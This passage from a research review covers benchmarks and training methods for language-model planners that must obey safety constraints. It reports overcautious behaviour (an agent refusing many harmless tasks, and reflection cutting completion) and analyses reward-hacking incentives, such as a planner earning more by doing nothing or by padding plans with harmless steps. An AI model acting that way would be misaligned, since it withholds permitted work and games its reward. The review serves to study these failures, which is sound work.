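LexiCon and CoPE combine compliance and validity in one score. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also reports compliance separately, for 307 household tasks. Its constraints rule out tools that models chose in earlier plans. If plans for removing wrinkles from a suit used an iron, a constraint might be that there is no iron at home, or that the user worries about tools that produce high heat. At the middle difficulty level, each task has about 20 constraints on what is available and 22 on what the user wants.

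A simulated user reveals each of these constraints only when the model's plan breaks it, and the model then tries again. The exchange ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when the model runs out of turns, or when its plans keep breaking known constraints but no new ones. Three language models then judge the final plan on whether the tools are available, whether those tools could physically do the job, whether the plan would achieve the goal, and whether it is safe. The plan must average at least 4 out of 5 on each criterion.

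In 91.2% of tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro ended with a plan that obeyed the constraints, but the plan also passed the judges in only 34.5% of tasks. For GPT-5, the figures were 89.6% and 67.8%. The procedure may widen this gap because it stops at the first compliant plan, whether or not the plan would work. However, Liu and colleagues report that giving models feedback on plan quality did not easily solve the problem.

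### Telling the planner about a rule that already applies

Adding a constraint to a task can make it harder, whereas telling the planner about a constraint already in force gives the planner information without changing the task.

In *SPOC*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating safety rules to a model that plans for a simulated one-armed household robot. In one condition, the instructions included the rules, for example that the robot must close a tap within three steps. In the other, the model received only the task and had to work out the rules. The compliance score for a task is zero if the robot breaks any rule, and a second score measures the share of sub-goals it completes.

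Stating the rules raised o4-mini's compliance from 1.3% to 28.0%, and its sub-goal completion from 27.9% to 43.7%. Eight of the ten models completed more sub-goals with the rules stated, one completed slightly fewer, and one completed none in either condition. The last, Qwen 2.5 3B, also scored zero for compliance, so a robot that does nothing does not seem to get credit for breaking no rules. The test has only 25 tasks, and if safety steps such as turning off an appliance also count as sub-goals, some of the improvement in sub-goal completion is automatic. Still, there is no sign that stating the rules generally made models worse at the task.

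A restriction on the robot's body did make the tasks harder. When Kim and colleagues barred the robot from interacting with other objects while its only hand was full, GPT-5 mini's compliance fell from 32.0% to 24.0%, and its sub-goal completion fell from 40.6% to 38.6%.

Stating a limit can also help with computer code. In *Substrate-Aware AI Agents*, Agrawal (2026) asked three models for a program that adds up the distances between all pairs of 8,000 points. A program that stores every distance at once needs about 256 MB for the distances alone. When the prompt stated limits of 128 MB of memory and ten seconds, all five of Claude Opus 5's programs were correct and stayed within the memory limit, compared with none of five when the prompt stated no limits. Stating the limits also raised the number of such programs from four to five for GPT-5.6 Sol and from none to two for Gemini 3.7 Flash.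 The programs also ran faster on average. With a stated limit of 96 MB, all 15 programs gave the right answer and 12 stayed within the limit, so the models did not give up correctness to save memory.

This was a single task with five programs per model in each condition, and Agrawal did not check whether an unrelated extra sentence would also have changed the results. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) did check this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. They had an open coding model repair faulty programs under a limit on the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Imposing the limit without telling the model cut the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%. Mentioning the limit raised the rate to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length, saying that the task was part of a batch of evaluations, raised it to 60.7%, so the improvement may not have come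 from knowing about the limit.

The two results are compatible. A model can infer from a memory limit which kind of program to write, and many of the programs in Agrawal's study changed in ways that suit a memory limit, such as handling the points in smaller blocks. An irrelevant sentence is unlikely to cause these changes. A token limit is harder to act on, because models are poor at predicting how many tokens they will use.

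A limit can also have little effect when the planner is failing for other reasons. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), models wrote programs for difficult computing problems and knew the time limit in advance. Making the limit ten times longer raised the average success rate only from 28.5% to 31.9%, because most of the failed programs were wrong or did not run.

### Constraints, longer plans and longer prompts

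TravelPlanner (2024) was an early test of whether language models could plan trips under constraints. Researchers still compare new benchmarks with it, as Liu and colleagues did in 2026, but its set of tasks is fixed, which is one reason Mantenoglou and colleagues built a task generator. On *WorldTravel* (2026), another travel benchmark, models produced feasible plans for 36.3% of trips with six or seven constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. GPT-5.2 did better but still fell from over 40% on trips with up to nine constraints to 13.5% on those with ten or eleven. The *WorldTravel* paper describes this as a capacity limit of about ten constraints. However, it compares different trips, and those with more constraints may also be harder in other ways.

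LexiCon has a related problem, because the shortest solution and the prompt both get longer as the number of constraints rises, and any of these three changes could lower the score. Adding constraints that the shortest plan already obeys would be one way to separate the effects, since this would lengthen the prompt but not the plan. LexiCon's generator rejects such constraints because it is designed to make tasks harder.

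Plan length matters even without added constraints. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, accuracy generally fell as the shortest solution grew longer, and it fell more steeply in a second version that blocked parts of the task. Prompt length may matter as well. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that instructions about format, persona and urgency could do large damage together even when each was harmless alone, but it acknowledges that the stricter prompts were also longer.

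*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) holds plan length fixed as constraints are added. Its puzzles are 4×4 boards on which numbered tiles slide into a blank space until they are in order. Some boards have one, two or three blocked cells that the blank must never enter, which is a simple *always* constraint. The shortest solution takes 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each combination of solution length and number of blocked cells has the same number of boards. The prompt also stays almost the same length, because a blocked cell is written as a different number in the grid.

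Each model had to write the whole solution at once, without tools or feedback. Three of the seven models solved every puzzle. The table shows the percentage solved by the other four. The length columns leave out plans with an illegal move, which made up less than 5% of any model's plans.

| Model | No blocked cells | Three blocked cells | 10-move solution | 40-move solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
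| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1 | 77.9 | 94.2 | 76.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 92.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2 | 51.7 | 85.2 | 41.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.7 | 52.5 | 80.4 | 31.9 |

For all four models, performance fell more when plans grew from 10 moves to 40 than when three blocked cells were added. This supports the view that longer plans account for much of the decline in benchmarks such as LexiCon. The evidence is not conclusive, because each blocked cell replaces a tile, leaving fewer tiles to put in order. Cheng and Ling also chose boards on which every move of a shortest solution brings a tile closer to its place, whereas LexiCon's constraints often force a detour. A blocked cell is also much easier to interpret than the sentences in CoPE, where translating the constraint greatly reduced performance even though a solver did the planning.

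The four models rarely made illegal moves, such as entering a blocked cell, and failed far more often by not reaching the goal. Together they produced 112 plans with an illegal move and 1,004 that were legal throughout but did not end at the goal.

### The strongest models in late 2026

LexiCon's published results go up to GPT-5, so they are limited evidence about the best current models. In the sliding puzzles, the three models with perfect scores were Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and one that Cheng and Ling call Astra, without giving a version number. They made no illegal moves, even on a separate set of boards with two or three blocked cells and shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 10% of that set.

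The remaining weakness of these three models is that they make more moves than necessary. Astra averaged about 8 extra moves on the main set and 71 on the longer one. Its score on the main set would drop from 100% to 26.7% if only shortest solutions counted, as they do in o3's Blocksworld figures.

Delivery planning shows a similar pattern. In *DualWorldBench* (2026), when new tasks arrived during the run, proprietary models earned 96.1% of the reward of a conventional offline solver, while open models earned 34.8%. The strongest models could produce complete routes, but those routes took longer than the solvers' routes.

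## Measurements that score safety and executability separately

Most of the benchmarks above give each plan a single verdict, so a lower score could mean more plans that don't work, more broken rules, or both. DESPITE, which Zhang and colleagues built from their robot tasks, scores safety and executability separately for 23 models. *CAPSafe* does the same for nine models and tests each under several prompts, so it can show whether a model that becomes safer also completes fewer tasks.

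### How DESPITE scores a plan that cannot run

DESPITE contains 12,279 tasks, which a language model wrote from household planning data, a database of social norms and US hospital injury records. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that passed the automatic checks. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table reaches the goal but adds one to a danger counter. Putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer also reaches the goal and leaves the counter at zero.

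Zhang and colleagues told each model the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. The state included the child near the table, but the prompt contained no warning that leaving the knife there was dangerous. DESPITE therefore tests whether a model can infer a constraint, whereas LexiCon tests whether it can obey a stated one. A low safety score on DESPITE may mean only that the model missed the danger, so it is not evidence that the model would fail to plan around a rule it had been given.

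Three of the benchmark's measures matter here:

- Feasibility, F, is the share of plans that are valid.
- Safety, S, is the share of plans that are valid and leave the danger counter at zero.
- Safety intention, SI, is the share of plans that leave the counter at zero when the validator forces every step to run.

To compute SI, the validator goes through the plan one action at a time. If a precondition does not hold, the validator changes the state so that it does, then applies all the action's effects, including any danger. It skips actions that do not exist in the task. Suppose a plan puts a knife in a drawer without opening the drawer first. The plan fails on both F and S, but it passes on SI because the validator treats the drawer as open. If the plan instead puts the knife on the table without first moving the robot there, the validator places the robot at the table and applies the action,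 which raises the danger counter, so the plan fails on SI too.

SI does not require the plan to reach the goal. An empty plan would pass vacuously, as would one made up entirely of nonexistent actions. This makes the SI of a very weak model hard to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B produced valid plans for only 0.5% of tasks but had an SI of 41.4%, and some of those passes may come from plans that did very little.

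### Safety as a product

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used 1,044 tasks that were difficult for a panel of seven models. Across the 23 models, S was close to F × SI, which accounted for 99% of the variation in S (R² = 0.99). The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | F | SI | F × SI | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 99.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
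| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 99.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 50.3 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5 | 52.0 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2 | 47.2 | 25.1 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 41.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

For Llama-3.1-405B, the product is 52.5% × 52.0% = 27.3%, while the measured S is 21.6%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek produce valid plans at almost the same rate, but GPT-5's plans are safe far more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids danger about as often as Llama-3.1-405B, but its S is twice as high because many more of its plans work.

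If making valid plans and avoiding danger are unrelated abilities, the share of plans that do both should equal the product of the two separate shares. For example, if 60 of 100 plans are valid and 50 avoid danger, 30 should do both. The overlap could be as small as 10 if avoiding danger tended to break plans, or as large as 50 if one skill produced both results.

Model size also affects the two measures differently. Among the 18 open models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in F, 12.0 in S and 4.5 in SI. Larger models therefore complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work. Three commercial reasoning models reached an SI of 71% to 81%, compared with 38% to 57% for the open models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but the companies have not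 published enough detail to confirm it.

The two measures also depend on different features of a task. Seven models attempted all 12,279 tasks, and reference plans were about one standard deviation longer for tasks that none of them could complete than for tasks that all of them completed. Plan length differed by only 0.2 standard deviations between tasks where no model avoided the danger and tasks where every model did. Danger was harder to avoid when safety required more extra actions, but the number of extra actions made almost no difference to whether models could complete the task. Dangers that involve social norms, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service, made up 15.7% of the tasks in which every model avoided the danger and 42.5% of those in which none did.

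In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini still completed nearly all the tasks, but its SI fell by 24.4 points, so a model can become less safe without becoming worse at planning.

### Why the product fits so well

The fit is less informative than an R² of 0.99 suggests, because F and SI overlap by construction. When a plan is valid, the validator has no preconditions to repair, so the plan passes SI exactly when it is safe. In 110,001 cases, Zhang and colleagues found no valid plan on which the two verdicts disagreed. This confirms that the software works as intended, but it does not test SI on invalid plans, which are the ones SI is needed for. They checked a sample of 50 invalid plans by hand, and the human verdicts matched SI in every case.

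If q is the share of failed plans that avoid danger, then:

SI = S + (1 − F) × q

When F is close to 1, the last term is nearly 0, so SI is nearly equal to S and F × SI fits whatever q is. When F is close to 0, S and F × SI are both close to 0. Five of the 23 models have an F above 90% and eight have an F below 20%, so these 13 models would lie fairly near the line in any case.

The ten models in between are a better test, and for all ten the product is higher than S because their valid plans were more likely to be dangerous than their failed ones. For Llama-3.1-405B, 41% of valid plans were safe, while the formula gives q = (52.0 − 21.6) / 47.5, meaning that 64% of failed plans avoided danger.

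This gap has several possible explanations. A failed plan may leave out the dangerous step along with other steps. Tasks with social dangers are also easier to complete, so they are over-represented among valid plans, and they are harder to complete safely. That explains only part of the gap for Llama-3.1-405B, since just 44% of its valid plans were safe even on tasks with physical dangers. Finally, there may be a real trade-off, where a model that attempts the safer plan has more steps to get right and so fails more often. DESPITE's published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

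Even if S equals F times SI exactly across models, each model could still produce fewer valid plans when it is made safer. For example, three models might produce valid plans for 30%, 60% and 90% of tasks (F) and all avoid danger half the time (SI), so that S is 15%, 30% and 45%. A more cautious prompt then raises SI to 70% for all three but lowers each model's F by 10 points, so S becomes 14%, 35% and 56%. S equals F times SI under both prompts, even though every model produces fewer valid plans under the cautious one. Researchers can detect this loss only by testing the same model under different prompts.

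### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

In the first part of *CAPSafe*, a model reads a description of a household scene and judges whether a single action, such as wiping a stove burner, is safe there. Half of the 1,000 cases are unsafe. The second part has 243 tasks, such as boiling a potato, in scenes with an average of 12 hazards and 96 objects. A typical task takes about 22 steps, and every task has at least one safe plan. A simulator runs the model's plan and checks for hazards before each action and again at the end, when an appliance might still be on.

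Qwen3-32B judged single actions most accurately, getting 92.6% right, but at best it completed only 31.3% of the tasks safely. Gemini-3-pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions. With the prompt that gave its highest rate of safe success, it completed 90.12% of all tasks and 78.19% safely, so about one in eight completed tasks involved a hazard. Its highest overall success rate, 93.83%, came from a different prompt.

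Part of this gap arises because a long plan offers many chances to make a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 96.4% of unsafe actions. If it faced 12 independent hazards per task and avoided each at that rate, it would avoid them all in 0.964¹² = 64% of tasks. Under its safest prompt, it avoided every hazard in 72% of tasks. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real hazards are not independent and a plan need not meet all 12. But it shows that a model can recognise hazards well, avoid them equally well while planning, and still produce many unsafe plans.

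Qwen3-32B completed at most 58% of the tasks under any prompt, so even with perfect safety it would have scored far below its result on single actions.

### Asking a model to check its own plan

The most direct evidence of a trade-off within a model comes from CAPSafe's reflection prompt. The model first writes a plan using safety guidelines and examples of safe plans. It then checks the plan for hazards and revises it before anything runs. The table shows the percentages before and after reflection.

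| Model | Success before | Success after | Safe success before | Safe success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 93.8 | 90.1 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3 | 78.6 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8 | 60.9 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.4 | 64.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.1 | 51.2 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.4 | 42.4 | 26.8 | 29.2 |
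| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.6 | 18.9 | 15.6 | 10.7 |

All nine models completed fewer tasks after reflection. Safe success rose for four and fell for five. Each figure comes from a single run, so a change of one or two points could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all nine models completed fewer tasks.

With reflection, Claude completed about nine fewer tasks but 25 more safely, because many of the plans it had completed unsafely became safe. GPT-5-mini completed about 46 fewer tasks, and 12 of that net loss were tasks it had previously completed safely. It found fewer solutions with reflection even though every task had one.

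### Caution, longer plans or new errors

Models might complete fewer tasks because they become too cautious. *SafeMind* (2025), another benchmark for household robots, found that ReAct, a method in which the model reasons before each action, had the highest safety rate of the existing methods tested but also refused many harmless tasks. The benchmark's own agent, with added safety modules, had a safety rate 24.5% higher than ReAct's and still completed 93.8% of tasks, so it did not need to refuse many tasks to be safer.

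Refusal is a less likely explanation in CAPSafe, because the reflection prompt tells the model to write a complete plan that still achieves the task and offers no option to decline. Some models are overcautious about single actions, but this does not predict which models lose the most tasks. Gemini-3-pro wrongly called 23% of safe actions unsafe and its success rate fell by 4 points, while GPT-5-mini wrongly called 16% unsafe and its success rate fell by 19.

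The loss could also come from longer plans. After reflection, models dealt with 32% of the hazards they met by adding a corrective action, such as washing a dirty plate, and with 11% by choosing a safer object, such as a clean plate. Each added action has its own preconditions. To wash a plate, for example, the robot must carry it to the sink, and it can hold only one object at a time. *CAPSafe* does not report how long the revised plans were or why they failed, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from added steps.

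The household tests by Lu and colleagues help separate the burden of extra steps from that of looking for hazards. Besides the prompt to identify hazards first, the researchers tried a general reminder about safety and a list of the exact safety conditions. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is the percentage completed safely.

| Model | General reminder | Identify hazards first | Conditions listed |
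|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |

With the conditions listed, GPT-4o doubled its rate of safe completion and lost only 5 points of success. When it had to find the hazards itself, it lost 27 points of success and its rate of safe completion did not rise. Claude shows a similar pattern. The added safety steps cannot explain most of the loss for these two models, because both completed far more tasks when the conditions were listed. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead lost more success with the conditions listed, perhaps because it tried to satisfy more of them.

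New errors during revision are therefore a plausible cause. A model that rewrites a plan without running it can break a step that used to work, without feedback to reveal the error. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tested reflection with feedback. The agent attempted a household task in a simulator, reflected on the result and tried again. On one set of 100 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 47% to 52%, and its safe success rate from 30% to 34%. On another set of 50, success rose from 60% to 72% and safe success from 60% to 68%.

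However, feedback did not clearly make the agent's successful plans safer. On the larger set, 64% of its successful plans were safe before reflection and 65% afterwards. On the smaller set, the share fell from 100% to 94%. The improvement came from completing more tasks, and a second attempt without reflection might have achieved some of it. These results do show that reflection need not reduce success when the feedback identifies which actions failed.

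### When a weak planner looks safe

A planner that often fails can appear to obey the rules because few of its plans get far enough to break them. The order of a verifier's checks can exaggerate this effect. Xu and colleagues' verifier in *SLoSa* checks the output's format, then preconditions, then safety, and then the goal. It labels a plan by the first check the plan fails, so a plan with an impossible action counts only as a precondition violation, even if the robot did something forbidden before that action.

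Scoring safety and executability separately can matter a lot. In a hypothetical example, two planners each write 100 plans under the rule that the robot must never unlock the green door.

| What happens in the plan | Weak planner | Better planner |
|---|---|---|
| The robot unlocks the door, then attempts an impossible action | 40 | 10 |
| The robot attempts an impossible action before unlocking the door | 40 | 10 |
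| The plan runs to the end, but the robot unlocks the door | 10 | 40 |
| The plan reaches the goal and the door stays locked | 10 | 40 |

Both planners unlock the door in 50 plans. The verifier's results depend on which check comes first:

| Result | Weak, preconditions first | Weak, safety first | Better, preconditions first | Better, safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition violations | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
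| Safety violations | 10 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Solutions | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

When preconditions are checked first, the better planner seems to break the safety rule four times as often as the weak one. If the two columns came from the same model before and after training, the training would appear to have made the model more dangerous, even though it had only made more of its plans executable. Checking safety first avoids this false impression but hides half of the precondition violations. The number of solutions is the same in either order.

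Before training, almost none of the smallest *SLoSa* model's outputs passed the format check, so hardly any could count as safety violations, whatever they contained.

Dividing by the number of plans that run to the end would help in this example, since half of those plans unlock the door for both planners. But this works only if the broken plans would have been as dangerous as the others, and the middle-ranking models in DESPITE suggest that this is not always true. Recording both kinds of failure for every plan is more reliable. *SIMMER* (2026), which tests six models on 100 cooking tasks, counts immediate failures, which stop an action from running, separately from latent ones, which silently spoil the result or make it unsafe. Depending on the model, 66% to 99% of plans had an immediate failure and 29% to 52% had a latent one. For the model at 99%, at least 28% of plans must have had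 both, so a verifier that stopped at the first failure could have missed many of the latent ones.

Separate scores can still mislead when reported alone. With CAPSafe's basic prompt, which gives no safety advice, Gemini-3-pro and the much smaller Qwen3-4B each avoided all hazards in 91 of 243 tasks (37.45%). Gemini completed 87 of its 91 tasks, and Qwen completed 29 of its 91. *CAPSafe* warns that a model may meet fewer hazards by straying from the task and handling irrelevant objects, and recommends comparing models by safe success.

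Lu and colleagues' safety measure has a similar weakness, because it counts a safety condition only if the robot takes the action that triggers it. With the conditions listed in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed under 2% of tasks but met 100% of the counted conditions that apply before a risky action. That score is based on very few cases, since the model's other scores imply that only about one in 22 of the conditions it triggered was of that type, compared with roughly a quarter of those in the benchmark.

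Failed actions can hide attempted violations outside robotics too. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that act through software tools. In complex scenarios, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden action in 82% of cases and carried one out in 41%. The two figures come from different versions of the test environment, so the difference between them is not an exact count of failed attempts. Still, counting only completed violations would have understated how often the model tried to break the rules.

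## Training experiments that change what the planner is rewarded for

CAPSafe's reflection prompt made all nine models complete fewer tasks, but unlike training, a prompt doesn't change the model itself. In most training experiments so far, planners trained to obey constraints have produced fewer plans that don't run or don't reach the goal. This suggests that compliance and validity don't always conflict, although most of the experiments changed other things along with the reward.

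### Copying plans, then learning from a verifier

Training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a task together with a correct plan, and training raises the probability that it would write that plan. For N tasks x₁, …, x_N with verified plans τ₁, …, τ_N, training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(τᵢ | xᵢ),

which gets smaller as the model finds the verified plans more likely. The model sees only correct plans at this stage, so it learns nothing directly from its own mistakes.

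The second stage is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several plans for the same task, and a verifier gives each a reward. Training then raises the probability of plans that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. Suppose four plans receive rewards of 1, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2. The average is −0.2, so the first plan becomes more likely, the two at −0.8 become less likely, and the last plan's probability barely changes. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

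Copying comes before reinforcement learning because an untrained model almost never receives a reward. For this reason, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, started reinforcement learning only after one round of copying.

### More plans that run, and fewer violations

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained open models on four planning domains: Blocksworld, Ferry (carrying cars by boat), Grippers (a robot moving objects between rooms) and Spanner (a worker collecting tools to tighten nuts). Each domain had its own constraints. In Grippers, for example, one gripper might be out of use for the whole plan. The classical planner OPTIC wrote the example plans, and the standard verifier VAL checked them.

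Before this training, 98% of Mistral-7B's Blocksworld plans broke a precondition. Copying reduced that to 20%, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 8%. The share of plans that solved the problem rose from 0% to 66% and then to 82%. Safety violations rose from 2% to 10%, then fell to 4%, but the 2% is low only because most of the early plans failed before the verifier reached the safety check.

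Fan and colleagues then trained two more models on all four domains at once. The table shows the percentage of plans with each outcome after copying alone and after reinforcement learning. Each domain had 50 test problems, so two percentage points equal one plan.

| Model and domain | Solution | Precondition violation | Safety violation | Goal missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Blocksworld | 70 → 88 | 24 → 12 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
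| Qwen3-14B, Ferry | 86 → 96 | 4 → 4 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Grippers | 92 → 98 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Spanner | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-8B, Blocksworld | 50 → 78 | 38 → 16 | 2 → 2 | 10 → 4 |
| Llama-8B, Ferry | 80 → 88 | 4 → 8 | 16 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-8B, Grippers | 66 → 82 | 22 → 14 | 8 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Llama-8B, Spanner | 92 → 94 | 8 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

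Only Llama-8B's Ferry results look at all like a trade-off. Safety violations fell from eight plans to two, while precondition violations rose from two to four, but the number of solutions still rose from 40 to 44.

*SLoSa* tested similar training on 200 prompts from the same four domains. Xu and colleagues also prompted two large commercial models without training them. GPT-5.6 Sol found solutions for 26.5% of the prompts, broke a precondition in 73% and broke a safety constraint in 0.5%. The 0.5% is weak evidence that the model plans safely, because the verifier never checked the 73% for safety. Of the 54 plans that ran to the end, one broke a constraint. Claude Sonnet 5 found solutions for 31% and broke a precondition in 55.5%.

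The smallest trained model, Qwen3-4B, reached 59% after copying and 70.5% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 23 solutions and removed 23 precondition violations, while safety violations stayed at one. Llama-8B and Qwen3-14B reached 74% and 76%.

These gains may not all come from the reward. Reinforcement learning also gave the models extra practice on new problems, and neither project trained a comparison model with the same amount of extra copying. Belcamino and colleagues ran a closer comparison, on tasks without added constraints. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on plans written in a compact format. After one round of copying and one of reinforcement learning, the model produced valid plans for 78.1% of problems, compared with 72.2% after three rounds of copying. But three rounds of copying in the ordinary plan format reached 82.9%, so the format mattered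 more than the switch to a verifier's reward.

### What the examples have to contain

Xu and colleagues' comparison of training examples, described earlier, also included a mixed data set of the same size. All its plans obeyed the constraint, but in half of its tasks the constraint did not change the usual plan. All three versions of Qwen3-4B learned only by copying the examples.

| Training examples | Solutions, % (95% interval) | Plans that ran and reached the goal, % | Share of those that broke a constraint, % |
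|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 3.5 (1.7–7.0) | 17.5 | 80.0 |
| Constraint mattered in half | 53.0 (46.1–59.8) | 56.0 | 5.4 |
| Constraint mattered in all | 59.0 (52.1–65.6) | 59.5 | 0.8 |

The middle column measures validity without regard to the constraints, so the first model could have scored well there by writing the usual plan. It wrote a valid plan for only 17.5% of problems, perhaps because the constraints made the test prompts unlike anything in its training. Training on compliant examples therefore improved validity as well as compliance.

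The benefit of using only constraints that matter is less certain, because the intervals for 53% and 59% overlap. The difference in violations is clearer. Six of 112 goal-reaching plans broke a constraint after training on the mixed set, and one of 119 did after training on the last set. A model trained on many constraints it can safely ignore may learn to ignore some that matter.

### Which failure costs more

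When a planner can't find a solution, the reward influences which kind of failure it produces. The three projects that reward plans based on a verifier's output rank these failures differently.

| Outcome | Fan and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Belcamino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs safely but misses the goal | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.3 to −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Breaks a precondition | −0.6 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.7 | −0.1 |
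| Breaks a safety constraint | −0.9 to −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 | no constraints |
| Unreadable | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues rank a safety violation as the worst fault in a readable plan because it breaks an explicit rule, whereas an impossible action need not lead to an unsafe state. Xu and colleagues rank precondition violations below safety violations because a plan that breaks off never produces a complete run to judge. A planner that can't find a solution therefore scores better with an impossible plan than with an unsafe one under Fan and colleagues' ranking, and worse under Xu and colleagues'.

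Precondition violations outnumber safety violations after training in both *SafeGen-LLM* and *SLoSa*, although the difference in order would suggest more impossible plans from the models in *SafeGen-LLM* and more forbidden ones from those in *SLoSa*. The order may still matter, because the projects' different training problems, group sizes and test problems could hide its effect. No one has trained the same model on the same problems under both orders.

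Fan and colleagues intend every plan in a worse category to score below every plan in a better one, but their published ranges for missed goals and precondition violations overlap between −0.4 and −0.3. A plan that attempts an impossible action near the end can score about −0.3, which is higher than the −0.4 for a plan that runs safely but achieves none of its goals.

A plan's score within its range depends on its progress. For violations, Fan and colleagues measure progress by dividing the number of the step that failed by the length of a known correct plan. If they had divided by the length of the model's own plan, the model could have raised its score by writing shorter plans. A model could still, in principle, raise its score by adding harmless steps before the one that fails, such as picking up a block and putting it down again.

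Xu and colleagues close that loophole by measuring distance to the goal. A classical planner finds the length of the shortest plan from the start, d₀, and from the point where the model's plan failed or ended, d. Progress is then

φ = (d₀ − d) / (d₀ + d),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It equals 0 if the plan got no closer to the goal and 1 if it got all the way. A range from l to h gives a reward of l + (h − l)(φ + 1)/2, so a plan that made no progress falls in the middle of its range.

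### When doing nothing pays

The calculation below uses Xu and colleagues' published ranges to work out when their reward favours a planner that does nothing, which they did not test.

If an empty plan breaks no constraint, it earns −0.2 for missing the goal with no progress. An attempt that breaks a precondition with no progress earns −0.8, and a solution earns 1. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise earns −0.8, its average reward is p − 0.8(1 − p). This exceeds −0.2 only if p is greater than one third, so a planner with a lower chance of success earns more on average by not trying. An empty answer might count as a format error, but picking up a block and putting it back would earn the same −0.2.

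Comparing plans within a group can raise this threshold. Fan and colleagues only subtract the group's average reward, which leaves the threshold at one third. Xu and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures the spread of its rewards. Suppose three of four plans do nothing and one makes an attempt. The attempt scores 1.2 more than the others if it succeeds and only 0.6 less if it fails, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Training then favors trying only if it works more than half the time.

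The chance of success needed to justify an attempt is lower if the constraint requires the robot to do something, such as visit an inspection point. An empty plan then breaks the constraint and receives a reward of about −0.5, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in six. The threshold is lower still under Fan and colleagues' reward if failed attempts break preconditions. An empty plan that meets none of the goals receives −0.4 and an attempt that fails halfway receives −0.45, so an attempt is worthwhile even with a 4% chance of success.

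If the models in *SLoSa* had learned to do nothing, more of their plans would have run safely without reaching the goal. The share of such plans stayed at 1.5% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 2.5% to 1.5% for Qwen3-14B. For Llama-8B it rose from 5.5% to 7.5%, or four more plans out of 200, while the number of solutions rose by 24. Copying had already raised all three models' success rates to between 59% and 67%, above the threshold at which trying is worthwhile, which is probably why they did not learn to do nothing. The incentive to do nothing would matter more for a weaker model, or on problems much harder than average.

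### Rewarding attention to the constraint

*SafeGen-LLM* and *SLoSa* both compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, which changes more than the reward. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, compare two versions of reinforcement learning that differ only in the reward. The baseline rewards a correct plan. CARL adds a small bonus that depends on how much the constraints in the prompt affect what the model writes:

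R = R_task + α × D(plan given the full prompt ∥ plan given the prompt without constraints).

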